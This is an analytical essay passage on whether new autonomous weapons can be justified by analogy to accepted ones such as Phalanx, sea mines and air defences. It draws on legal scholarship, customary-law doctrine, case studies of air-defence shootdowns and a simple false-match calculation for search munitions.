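Schmitt and Thurnher also argue from fairness. In their view, the law cannot hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than weapons that people operate. Some critics had objected that enemies could trick a machine by concealing their weapons. But fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries to fool human-operated weapons, and nobody calls those weapons unlawful for that reason. Anyone who thinks the trick matters more with a machine should therefore explain why. One possible reason is that soldiers learn from such tricks, while a machine might fall for the same one every time.

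For new weapons in general, though, international law puts the first burden on governments. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and many lawyers think this duty also binds states that have not joined the protocol. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) writes that most states do not publicly acknowledge carrying out such reviews. She also reports a complaint that governments can easily evade a review by presenting a new weapon as a minor modification of an approved one. Changes to the American B61 nuclear bomb, for example, set off a debate over whether it had become a new weapon. Using the continuity argument this way is risky because the government skips the review that might have found a difference.

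### Whether existing rules are enough

In her 2015 article, Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful, yet she calls for new international rules without delay. These positions are consistent because she asks why the weapons in service are lawful.

One of the rules Crootof considers is proportionality, which forbids an attack that commanders should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. She agreed with the lawyer Sebastian Wuschka that computers could not yet make this judgement, but he concluded that any use of an autonomous weapon would be unlawful. She replied in Völkerrechtsblog's *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (2015) that the commander can make the judgement before launch. A commander who sends out a Harpy knows what kind of object it will attack, roughly where, and for how long, and can decide whether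 any strike it might make would be acceptable.

These limits are the R in Crootof's argument. In 2015 she thought it would be unlawful to deploy the weapon on a long mission or in unknown territory, because a commander could not foresee what it would meet. She mentions EATR, a project to build a robotic ground vehicle that could stay out for long periods by foraging for plants as fuel.

Many of the treaty rules she suggests would turn such limits into law. States might permit autonomous weapons in the deep sea and outer space but prohibit them in cities. They might require the weapons to stay in one place, or to attack only objects. A weapon might also have to check in with an operator at intervals and shut down if nobody renewed its permission. CAPTOR and Phalanx already meet several of these conditions, but only because designers and navies chose them, and the designer of the next weapon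 may choose differently.

Schmitt and Thurnher think existing law would forbid some autonomous weapons outright and severely limit the use of others. They also warn that a ban could deprive armies of weapons that would harm fewer civilians. Crootof agrees that existing law applies, but thinks it leaves gaps.

Her 2018 article describes several of these gaps. Legal reviewers assume that they will see any significant change to a weapon before anyone uses it, but a weapon that learns in the field could change after they approve it. Criminal liability is another gap, because war crimes law generally punishes only people who act intentionally or recklessly. If an autonomous weapon unexpectedly destroys a hospital, there may be nobody to punish, and the victims may receive no compensation.

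A faulty missile can already cause the same injustice, so this gap isn't entirely new. Crootof expects it to matter more with autonomous weapons because complex software can fail in ways that nobody foresees. An earlier weapon's smooth record can't settle whether the rules about accidents are adequate, since only accidents test those rules.

### One deployment at a time

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, draws the strongest conclusion, that a commander may use the weapon, but only for particular attacks. He says that armies have used autonomous weapons lawfully for decades, and his examples include homing torpedoes. Those torpedoes are semi-autonomous by the US definition, so part of the record he cites involves a different class of weapon.

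His main argument relies on a comparison with ordinary bombs. He argues that distinction is a rule about attacks. Nobody expects a bomb to recognise civilians, and the people who drop it are responsible for where it lands.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with an office building next door. Five to ten civilians work in the centre alongside the military staff. The target is so important that the law would tolerate up to 20 civilian deaths. The attackers can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attackers expect it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. The attackers would even have to choose the drone, because the law requires them to keep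 civilian harm as low as they feasibly can.

One could object that the bomb kills civilians because they are near the target, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. That would be a relevant difference under premise 5. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks. In his view, the commander aims at the command centre in either case, and the drone merely executes a process, as a guided missile does. Wood acknowledges that this legal claim is controversial. The case is also easier than most real ones, because Wood can stipulate how many mistakes the drone will make. Real commanders would have to estimate the number from tests in similar buildings.

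Wood applies similar reasoning to wounded soldiers. An attacker's legal duty depends on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that an enemy can no longer fight, while the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot, so the pilot has a lighter duty. By this standard, a ground robot with good cameras at close range would have to take more care than a weapon fired from far away.

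He offers neither a blanket ban nor blanket permission. An anti-tank weapon that might mistake a bulldozer for a tank could be lawful on one battlefield and unlawful near a building site. A continuity argument tries to carry approval over from one deployment to the next, and this dependence on context makes that hard.

### Theories of analogy and precedent

People have argued explicitly from analogy in science, philosophy and law since antiquity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*. The British philosopher Mary Hesse gave an influential account of such arguments in *Models and Analogies in Science*, where she compared gas molecules with billiard balls. She called their known likenesses, such as moving and colliding, the positive analogy. Known differences, such as billiard balls having colours while molecules do not, make up the negative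 analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the features that nobody has checked yet, and scientists find it the most useful part because it suggests what to look for.

An army might cite Phalanx as the precedent for a gun that protects a base from small drones. The positive analogy is that both guns detect objects by radar and fire automatically. The negative analogy includes the people who live near the base. How often the new gun would fire at a bird or a hobbyist's drone belongs to the neutral analogy until someone tests it. A defender who says that no other difference matters often means only that nobody has found one, and that claim is much better supported after trials.

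Hesse also held that shared features support a further conclusion only if they have some causal connection to it. Painting the army's gun the same grey as Phalanx, for example, would not make it any safer. Premise 3 therefore picks out the features that made the old system acceptable.

Courts have a more developed practice of reasoning from precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, by Grant Lamond, explains that a precedent applies to a later case only if the two are the same in all relevant respects. A later court must either follow a binding precedent or "distinguish" it by pointing to a relevant difference.

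In Lamond's example, a trustee wrongly gives away property held for someone else, and a court rules that the recipient, who paid nothing, must return it. In a later case, the recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may decide that this recipient can keep it. The new ruling must include every fact the old one relied on and still give the old case the same result.

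A critic who accepts Phalanx but rejects the truck-hunting munition can reason like the later court. Suppose the earlier ruling was that a weapon may choose its own targets. The critic can narrow this to weapons that stay beside their crew and fire only at objects heading straight for them. Phalanx meets these conditions, but the truck-hunting munition does not. A defender who calls the critic inconsistent has to explain why the added conditions are irrelevant.

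Courts also have to decide how broadly to read a precedent. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer was liable. The case might be a precedent about ginger beer, drinks, or any product that can hurt people if its maker is careless. Lawyers settle this by reading the court's reasons. Defenders of new weapons face the same choice with Phalanx, which could be a precedent for guns that shoot down missiles near a ship or for machines that select targets. To justify the broader reading, they have to go back to the reasons for accepting Phalanx.

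In a 2018 article, Crootof adds that the choice of comparison can decide the legal question in advance. If an autonomous weapon is like other weapons, it is lawful as long as someone can use it lawfully, but if it is like a soldier, it has to obey the laws of war itself, which she thought no machine could yet do. She finds that both sides switch between the two comparisons. Opponents say that robots would make bad soldiers, then cite successful bans on other weapons. Defenders call the robots mere weapons, then praise them for never getting tired or angry. Crootof admits to doing the same in her earlier work.

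She thinks animals may be the best comparison, since they act independently and unpredictably but cannot learn the laws of war. In the Second World War, Soviet trainers taught dogs to carry explosives under German tanks. The dogs had practised on Soviet diesel tanks, so on the battlefield they went looking for those instead. Even this comparison gives lawyers little guidance, because there is almost no international law about animals in combat. She accepts that most autonomous weapons now in use are similar enough to other weapons to be governed by the same law. But "the analogy that works today will not necessarily work tomorrow", and she wants new rules for the cases that no comparison fits.

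### Rejecting the old system too

If the old system and the new one are alike in every way that matters, consistency requires the same verdict on both, which can mean accepting the new system or rejecting the old one. Lamond observes that courts often have to follow earlier decisions even when they think them wrong, but individuals are free to decide that they made a mistake. Nobody has to keep accepting a weapon just because navies have accepted it for 40 years. The earlier acceptance is good evidence if the people who decided had enough time and information and heard the arguments against it, and otherwise it counts for little.

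Opinions about weapons change. Schmitt and Thurnher note that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because more accurate weapons have raised the standard. A defender in 1950 could have cited those bombs as an accepted precedent for an equally inaccurate new bomb, but the argument would have weakened as accuracy improved.

Some critics reject certain existing weapons as well as new ones. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, listed minimum conditions for human control over every attack. Crootof points out that these conditions would forbid many weapons now in use. Scharre took a similar result as evidence that such standards were badly designed, but the group could answer that some of those weapons should be forbidden.

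This answer is easier to give for some weapons than for others. Most governments have given up anti-personnel mines. Rejecting Phalanx would leave sailors with little protection against missiles that arrive faster than a crew can react, and Crootof expects states to resist giving up weapons that do something no other weapon can. Critics who want to keep Phalanx therefore need to distinguish it, as the later court did with the trust property.

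International law complicates this freedom to reconsider because part of it is custom, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law. Years of unchallenged use can therefore help make a practice lawful. For this reason, Crootof wants states to write rules early, before their own practice settles the matter.

### Long use as evidence

Defenders can point to a track record as a good reply to the demand for reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they were right to trust it. Likewise, a weapon that crews have fired many times with few mistakes is probably safe in the conditions where they fired it, even if nobody can state R in full. The crews may also know more about handling it than anyone has written down.

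A longer clean record is stronger evidence of a low error rate. If a weapon has probability *p* of hitting the wrong target each time it fires, and the firings are independent, the chance of *n* firings without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls below 5 per cent when *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 300 clean firings, one can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but after 30, only that it is below about 10 per cent.

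The relevant measure is therefore how often a weapon has fired, and years in service can be misleading. CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk were never fired in combat, so only their tests count.

A weapon's track record also reflects how people used it. Crootof writes of autonomous weapons with a "proven track record", but also notes that Aegis may have played a part in the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew decided to fire, so the disaster is not direct evidence about automatic firing, and neither are successes in which a person approved the shot. Outsiders often can't separate the record of automatic firing from the record of firing that people approved, because, as Crootof observes, it is hard for them to tell how autonomous a system is.

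The reply works best when little has changed. A navy that installs Phalanx on another class of ship can rely almost entirely on the existing record. An army that puts a similar gun on land has to build a new record, because the gun will operate near aircraft and buildings that ships rarely have around them.

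## Whether the earlier weapons were accepted, and on what terms

People who cite a weapon's long record often add that the world has accepted it. They may mean that governments have used it for years without protest, that it is lawful, that people with the power to refuse it weighed the arguments and approved it, or that it is justified by good reasons, whether or not anyone has examined them.

A weapon can be used without protest, permitted by law, or judged justified after deliberation, and any of these can be true without the others. For most of the twentieth century, armies laid anti-personnel mines with little protest and under few legal limits, but most governments later decided that the military advantage did not justify the harm. Pentagon leaders considered LOCAAS and rejected it, but their decision did not make it unlawful.

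Arguments go wrong when "accepted" changes meaning. A defender may start from the fact that dozens of militaries run automatic air defences and that few governments complain. The defender then calls these weapons accepted, which listeners take to mean lawful, and says that governments settled the question in the 1980s, which implies that somebody debated it. A critic then seems to be disputing a decision that nobody made. Luckey's appeal to decades of use invites this reading, though most Americans had no say in the matter and probably little idea of what these defences could do. Opponents can make a similar mistake by treating the treaty against landmines as proof that mines could never be justified, even though governments sometimes make bad treaties.

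### What silence proves

Crootof explicitly argued that because autonomous weapons have long been used with little criticism, they cannot be unlawful as a class. Use without protest is some evidence that a weapon is lawful, and international lawyers have a method for judging how strong that evidence is.

A general practice becomes customary law only if states follow it in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Governments usually greet a visiting head of state with a guard of honour, but they do it from courtesy, so a host who left out the guard would be rude but would not break the law. Governments also refrain from putting a visiting head of state on trial, and this practice is customary law because they believe the law requires it.

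Governments seldom explain why they do not object to a practice, so lawyers often have to infer from their silence whether they accept it as law. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a failure to react over time can be evidence of acceptance, but only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Phalanx meets these conditions only in part. Other governments have known about the gun since around 1980 and could have objected, but they had little reason to, because a gun that shoots down missiles close to its own ship threatens almost nobody except an attacker. Their silence is fair evidence that they think navies may use such a gun, but poor evidence that they would accept a loitering munition that hunts vehicles near a border, which would give neighbouring states a reason to object.

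Governments also cannot protest against practices they don't know about. Outsiders know that Patriot has an automatic mode, but they rarely know when crews switch it on, because militaries keep much of their rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire) secret. A lack of protest is therefore better evidence that governments accept a weapon's existence than that they accept how much its crew controls it.

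Governments have protested when air defences killed civilians. In 1989 Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down, and the two countries settled in 1996. But Iran relied on treaties that protect civil aviation and did not ask the court to rule on automated weapons, so the case is not evidence that Iran either accepted or rejected automatic air defence.

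Critics who rely on restraint face the same difficulty. The United States never fielded LOCAAS, but a government can decline to field a weapon without believing that the law forbids it. The International Court of Justice faced this problem with nuclear weapons in 1996. No state had used one in war since 1945, but the court would not infer a customary ban, because states disagreed deeply about whether their restraint reflected a legal duty.

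### Sea mines and landmines

Governments accepted some older weapons on written terms. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship bumps into them. Many broke loose and went on sinking neutral vessels. Governments meeting at The Hague in 1907 responded with Convention VIII. It forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the crew losing control of them, and it forbids anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose. Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. A navy that lays anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If it can no longer watch over the mines, it must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow.

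The delegates tolerated a weapon that attacked whatever touched it, provided it stayed in one place or soon became harmless. Anyone who cites the sea mine as an early autonomous weapon has to include these limits in the terms on which it was accepted.

The convention's limits have gaps. It applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. It prohibits minefields off an enemy's coast only if their sole purpose is to stop merchant ships, and a navy could claim another purpose. It also regulates only contact mines, but by 1939 Germany was laying magnetic mines, which could sink a ship without touching it. CAPTOR was triggered by sound, so the terms that governments approved in 1907 do not cover it either, although the US Navy followed much the same idea by anchoring it.

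Most governments first regulated anti-personnel landmines and later banned them. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, or Ottawa treaty, prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of mines that a person sets off. Its members have destroyed more than 53 million of these mines. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, points out that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

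The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before five European countries left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. Finland, which had ratified the treaty only in 2012, followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. With Lebanon now a member, the treaty binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

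The United States never joined the treaty, which also prohibits "non-persistent" mines, meant to stop working after a time. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets American commanders use these mines anywhere in the world.

The five departing governments cited the threat from Russia. They did not argue that mines had become better at sparing civilians, who made up about 84 per cent of the 6,929 people whom mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured in 2025. The reasons for giving up mines remained, but these governments now thought the threat outweighed them. Mines are therefore an awkward precedent for both defenders and opponents of new weapons, because 162 states ban them, which is hardly acceptance, but the matter is not settled. Poland's deputy defence minister told the Associated Press (2026) that Poland would use mines to defend its eastern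 border.

### Norms that grow without debate

Automatic air defences never had a public debate like the one over mines. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that norms, or shared standards of appropriate behaviour, can also arise without such debate, from the way militaries develop, test, train with and deploy a weapon. Scholars of international relations had mostly studied norms as products of open argument, such as the long negotiations over nuclear weapons.

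Some scholars distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works. Suppose a navy finds that its sailors are too slow to approve every shot, so it lets a computer fire and trains the sailors to watch for faults. Other navies buy the same equipment and copy the training. Years later, diplomats agree that humans must keep an appropriate degree of control over weapons, and they ask the navies what that means in practice. The navies describe the procedure they already have. A procedure chosen for speed then defines what the moral rule requires, although nobody defended the procedure on moral grounds.

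The 2018 article sets out a research programme and offers only a few examples, and habits are easy to mistake for norms. A military may continue a practice because it sees no alternative, without thinking it right. A government's claim that its practice is the proper standard is better evidence of a norm, and *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes an example. In 2014 the British government told Parliament that a human assessed every target in British operations. It added that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx found their own targets, but that even with these "a human is required to authorise weapons release". If the gun was in automatic mode, the authorisation can only have been the decision to switch that mode on. The government would then have been counting one decision, made before any target appeared, as control over every shot that followed.

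### The evidence from air defence

Bode and Watts looked for such a norm in 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. Eleven defend a ship or base at short range, eleven cover a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They described which steps of an attack each system performs and how upgrades had changed this. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly it reacts and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target, and if necessary call off the attack, in that time.

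Bode and Watts drew their information from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries, research institutes and the press. Manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate, and "autonomous" means different things in different brochures, so Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite. Reaction times also describe what a machine can do in automatic mode, not how often crews use that mode.

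They then examined five cases in which air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. In two of them, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Patriot fired on only 11 occasions in that campaign. A third friendly jet, an F-16, escaped because its pilot noticed the radar lock and attacked the battery.

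The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes on radars. Its criteria were based on many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew checked for the radio reply that marks a friendly aircraft and received none. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. A human made the decision, but almost everything the crew knew about the target came from the system, which had misidentified it.

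The Army's trust in Patriot rested partly on a doubtful record. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials claimed that Patriot, in automatic mode, had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A report for a congressional committee put the figure below 9 per cent. There were also accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was still confident enough to cut its crews' training and experience before the next war.

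In January 2020, hours after Iran attacked bases housing American troops, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Russian-made Tor-M1 at a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and could not get through to ask for permission to fire. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Outsiders do not know whether the Tor-M1 was in manual or automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual is more likely, because an airliner flies so unlike a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them.

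Bode and Watts also include Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile from a Buk launcher destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The launcher was probably working without the radar and command vehicles that normally support it, and nobody has established how much its crew left to the machine.

The fifth case is the Vincennes. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The frigate's captain had watched the jet and decided not to fire. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter diving towards them, though the ship's displays showed it climbing. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar, the captain decided to fire, and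 all 290 people on the plane died.

Pentagon investigators concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed", since it could not tell one type of aircraft from another and people had to make that judgement. The American frigate Sides had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire. Bode and Watts dispute that the crew alone was at fault. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet approaching an aircraft carrier to land. The captain of the Vincennes did not know this, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found the American jet instead.

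Automation clearly misled the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, and on the Vincennes it added to a human mistake. In the Tor and Buk cases, the evidence is too thin to tell whether automation contributed. Each crew was on alert in or near a war, with little time and an incomplete picture of who was in the sky.

Bode and Watts conclude that air defences have set "important and problematic precedents" for autonomous weapons. Operators keep the formal power to decide, but they often lack the time, information or understanding to use it. Having too little to do between emergencies makes it hard for them to stay alert, and they are suddenly overloaded when an emergency comes. Bode and Watts argue that states have come to treat this as normal. They agree with Work and Luckey that the new weapons continue an old practice, but they see this as a reason to examine the old practice more closely.

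Even where lawmakers set terms, practice could weaken them. After deliberation, Congress approved automatic missile defence on the condition, in US law since 1987, that certain systems fire only after an "affirmative human decision". Bode and Watts count Patriot among these systems. But nobody has defined the phrase, and John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for many years, judged that the Army could satisfy the law with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

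### Replies from defenders

Defenders can answer that decades of use without protest are evidence of acceptance, and that even some opponents have accepted some of these weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a treaty on autonomous weapons, said that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Its reasons were that these systems work within tight limits, fire at munitions instead of people, and let a human override them. An opponent's approval is stronger evidence than the silence of a government that had no reason to speak. But the campaign's reasons would not carry over to a weapon that attacks people. Bode and Watts add that the campaign was judging how the systems are set up, while their own evidence concerns how crews cope under pressure.

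Automation may also have prevented an unknown number of disasters. The Stark's Phalanx gun was in standby when the missiles struck, and 37 sailors died after a human decision not to fire. The gun might not have stopped the missiles, but the case shows that too little automatic defence can also lead to deaths. Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how operators fail, but not how often, or whether crews with less automation would have done better. A fair comparison would need the number of attacks that automatic systems stopped and the number of wrong shots under each mode, and militaries seldom publish either.

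Accidents also happen when people are fully in charge. Defenders can cite the Vincennes, where the crew misread a correct display. Bode and Watts list the 1983 loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a similar case, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot that airliner down, so it is better evidence for their opponents. Militaries that expect an attack can mistake airliners for enemies even without automation. Bode and Watts can still make the narrower claim that automation has not removed such mistakes and has given operators a supervisory job that people do badly, and their evidence supports this well.

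Militaries also made changes after the accidents. The US Navy spent seven years on research after 1988 and redesigned the Aegis displays. After 2003, American commanders made Patriot crews get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. Hawley thought this rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Bode and Watts accept that militaries changed their tactics, but reply that none of them reconsidered whether to keep automating. That is true of the cases they describe, though a military that had just seen how much asking permission slowed Patriot down had a practical reason to keep automating.

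### Loitering munitions and later work

Loitering munitions make it harder to tell what practice governments are supposed to have accepted. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) draws on a 2023 study of these weapons by Bode and Watts. At least 15 militaries had them in service. Most manufacturers said that a human approves or supervises each attack, yet many of the weapons seemed able to attack without human approval or supervision. The models built to attack people could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the situation on the ground could change considerably between launch and strike.

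Outsiders may know little about how a weapon is used, as with the Turkish Kargu-2. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator always carries out the mission, but it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. Other governments could hardly accept or reject the practice without knowing which account was true. Their silence therefore fails the International Law Commission's test for acceptance, which requires that they were in a position to react.

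Bode applies the same reasoning to software that helps staff choose targets, where a person still makes the final decision but may rely too heavily on the program's suggestions. She argues that states have built up a weak standard of human control over decades through many separate choices, and that the result is "not intentional". She wants governments to choose a standard openly, so that acceptance would in effect rest on deliberate approval rather than on use without protest. They would start with what they expect the human to do, which might be to take responsibility, catch the machine's errors, stop it in an emergency or protect the dignity of those it targets. These jobs call for different kinds of control.

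In 2021, Bode and Watts proposed that international law require operators to understand how a system picks its targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices. Taken strictly, this would rule out any defence that fires within six seconds, including some familiar weapons, because nobody can question a choice in that time. Governments that want to keep such defences would have to apply the requirement to the decision to switch on the automatic mode. The officer who makes that decision would need to know what else is likely to be in the air and what the system tends to mistake for a missile.

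## When a difference of degree becomes a threshold

A difference of degree becomes a threshold when it is so large that the reasons for accepting the old system no longer apply to the new one, even if nobody can say exactly where that happened. Defenders of a new weapon often argue that it differs from an accepted one only in degree. For example, a new drone might stay up longer than the Harpy or search more ground, and defenders are usually right that nobody can name the minute or the square mile at which it became another sort of weapon. But people accepted the old weapon for particular reasons, and a gradual increase can undermine those reasons as thoroughly as a sudden one.

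### The heap of wheat

The sorites paradox, named from the Greek word for "heap" and usually credited to the philosopher Eubulides, has the same structure. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and after enough steps, nor do a million.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) points out that the argument also works backwards. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never destroys a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Arguments about weapons can go wrong in both directions too. A defender can start with a gun that is allowed to fire by itself for one minute, argue that one more second can't matter, and keep adding seconds until a drone may hunt by itself for a month. A critic can start by calling the month-long drone unacceptable and subtract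 seconds until the one-minute gun is unacceptable as well. If the premise that one second never matters can prove both conclusions, it supports neither.

The paradox also arises only if the two ends of the series differ. If a minute and a month of unsupervised hunting were equally acceptable, there would be no paradox. Anyone who argues that the weapons are alike because no line divides them therefore needs separate evidence that they are alike.

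Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning. Some think a sharp line exists but we cannot know where it is. Others think the word "heap" has no exact boundary, so some piles are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not, but a million grains count as a heap wherever one reasonably draws the line. On both accounts, the cases at the ends remain clear.

Lawmakers still have to draw lines in the middle. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson discusses the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's example of a law that requires the state to prosecute people "within a reasonable time". One more day never seems to make a delay unreasonable, yet at some point a court must release a defendant whose case hardly differs from that of the last one it tried. Replacing the phrase with an exact number of days would not remove the arbitrariness, because the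 number might fit the reasons for the law badly. A treaty that let drones hunt unsupervised for 30 minutes would be arbitrary in both ways. A drone that hunted for 31 minutes would be barely more dangerous, and half an hour is a long time above a city but a short time above an ocean. Such a limit might still be worth having, as speed limits are.

Critics of autonomous weapons should not rely on the heap paradox either. Someone who opposes a modest new weapon because it must lead, step by step, to swarms that hunt people is making a slippery slope argument. Asgeirsson observes that the respectable versions of such arguments depend mostly on evidence about likely consequences. The critic has to show that armies would take the later steps.

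### What can change between an old weapon and a new one

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, traces the difficulty with autonomous weapons to the fact that their surroundings trigger them, so whoever activates one does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. This separates the decision to use force from its result in time, space and understanding. Older weapons kept that separation small, or confined it to places where it did little harm. The table lists the main variables on which a new weapon can differ from older ones and, for each, the reason for accepting the precedents that a change can defeat.

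| Variable | Change that matters | Reason for acceptance that it can defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | From missiles and radars to ordinary vehicles or people | Nearly everything that matches the target profile is a lawful target |
| Civilians | From empty sea to places where people live and travel | A mistake would probably hurt nobody |
| Search area | From a few hundred yards to many square miles | The crew knows what is there |
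| Duration | From seconds or minutes to hours or days | What the crew knew at launch is still true when the weapon strikes |
| Supervision | From a crew beside the weapon to nobody, or one person for many weapons | Someone can stop a malfunction before it does more damage |
| Recognition | From hand-written rules to software that learned from examples | Engineers can say in advance what the weapon will attack |
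| Numbers | From a few weapons to thousands | Mistakes are few, and each weapon needs people to run it |
| Cost | From expensive to nearly disposable | Crews have a reason not to fire at doubtful targets |
| Spread | From a few armed forces to anyone with money | The users are trained and answer to a government |

The first row covers how long a target remains lawful, as well as the difference between machines and human beings. Warships and incoming missiles are military by nature, so a commander can reasonably assume that anything matching their profile will remain a lawful target for as long as the weapon runs. A bridge is a lawful target only while its destruction would bring a military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that with targets like bridges, the commander's assumption may become outdated during the attack unless somebody keeps watching. The wounded soldiers in Crootof's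 argument are a harder case because a person's status can change within seconds.

Supervision can also weaken gradually without formally ending. One person watching a hundred drones officially supervises each of them. If ten drones find targets in the same few seconds, that person can check perhaps one or two.

People probably overrate learned recognition more often than any other variable. Critics have a serious point about software that keeps adapting after activation, which some experts call "unpredictable by design". But armies can also train software, freeze it and then test it like any other component. Its inner workings may remain obscure, and it may fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person. Boulanin and colleagues regard this obscurity as a separate problem. They also note that weapons running on fixed rules are hard to predict, because the outcome depends on what is nearby when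 a rule is triggered.

### How area and surroundings multiply mistakes

For weapons that search, one can put rough numbers on a difference of degree. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, worked out the mathematics at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. The first ingredient is how many lookalikes there are per square mile, meaning objects similar enough to a real target that they might fool the weapon. The second is the chance that the weapon misreads each one it meets. Multiplying these two numbers by the area searched gives the expected number of false matches:

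expected false matches = area × lookalikes per square mile × chance of misreading each

LOCAAS could search 62 square miles. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is one lookalike for every two square miles and that the seeker misreads 2 per cent of them. The weapon would pass about 31 lookalikes, and the expected number of false matches would be 62 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.62.

A munition that destroys itself when it attacks can make only one wrong attack, so the more useful figure is the chance of at least one false match. If lookalikes are scattered at random, the chance of no false match is *e*^(−0.62), or about 54 per cent, so the chance of a wrong attack is about 46 per cent. The calculation ignores real targets, which the munition might find and attack first.

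Doubling the area to 124 square miles doubles the expected number to 1.24 and raises the chance of a wrong attack to about 71 per cent. Over the 1,500 by 500 feet that one Sensor Fuzed Weapon covers, the same invented figures give about a one in 3,700 chance of a wrong attack. The seeker and its software are identical in all three cases. Over water with no lookalikes, the expected number is close to zero however far the weapon flies.

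Risk rises smoothly with the area searched, so no particular square mile makes the search dangerous, just as no single grain of wheat makes a heap. But a commander who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of a wrong attack can calculate that the weapon may search about 5 square miles. That limit depends on a judgement about acceptable harm, so it would change with the stakes. Mistaking a burnt-out truck for a target matters much less than mistaking a bus for one.

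How often a seeker picks the wrong target depends on both its chance of misreading an object and the number of lookalikes in the area. Jacques's example is a Scud missile launcher in the desert, which a seeker would confuse with something else far less often than it would a command van near a highway junction. Manufacturers who advertise a low error rate are therefore giving commanders only half of the information they need.

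Duration doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects two of the numbers in it. A longer flight usually covers more ground, and it gives lookalikes time to arrive.

### Four hard cases

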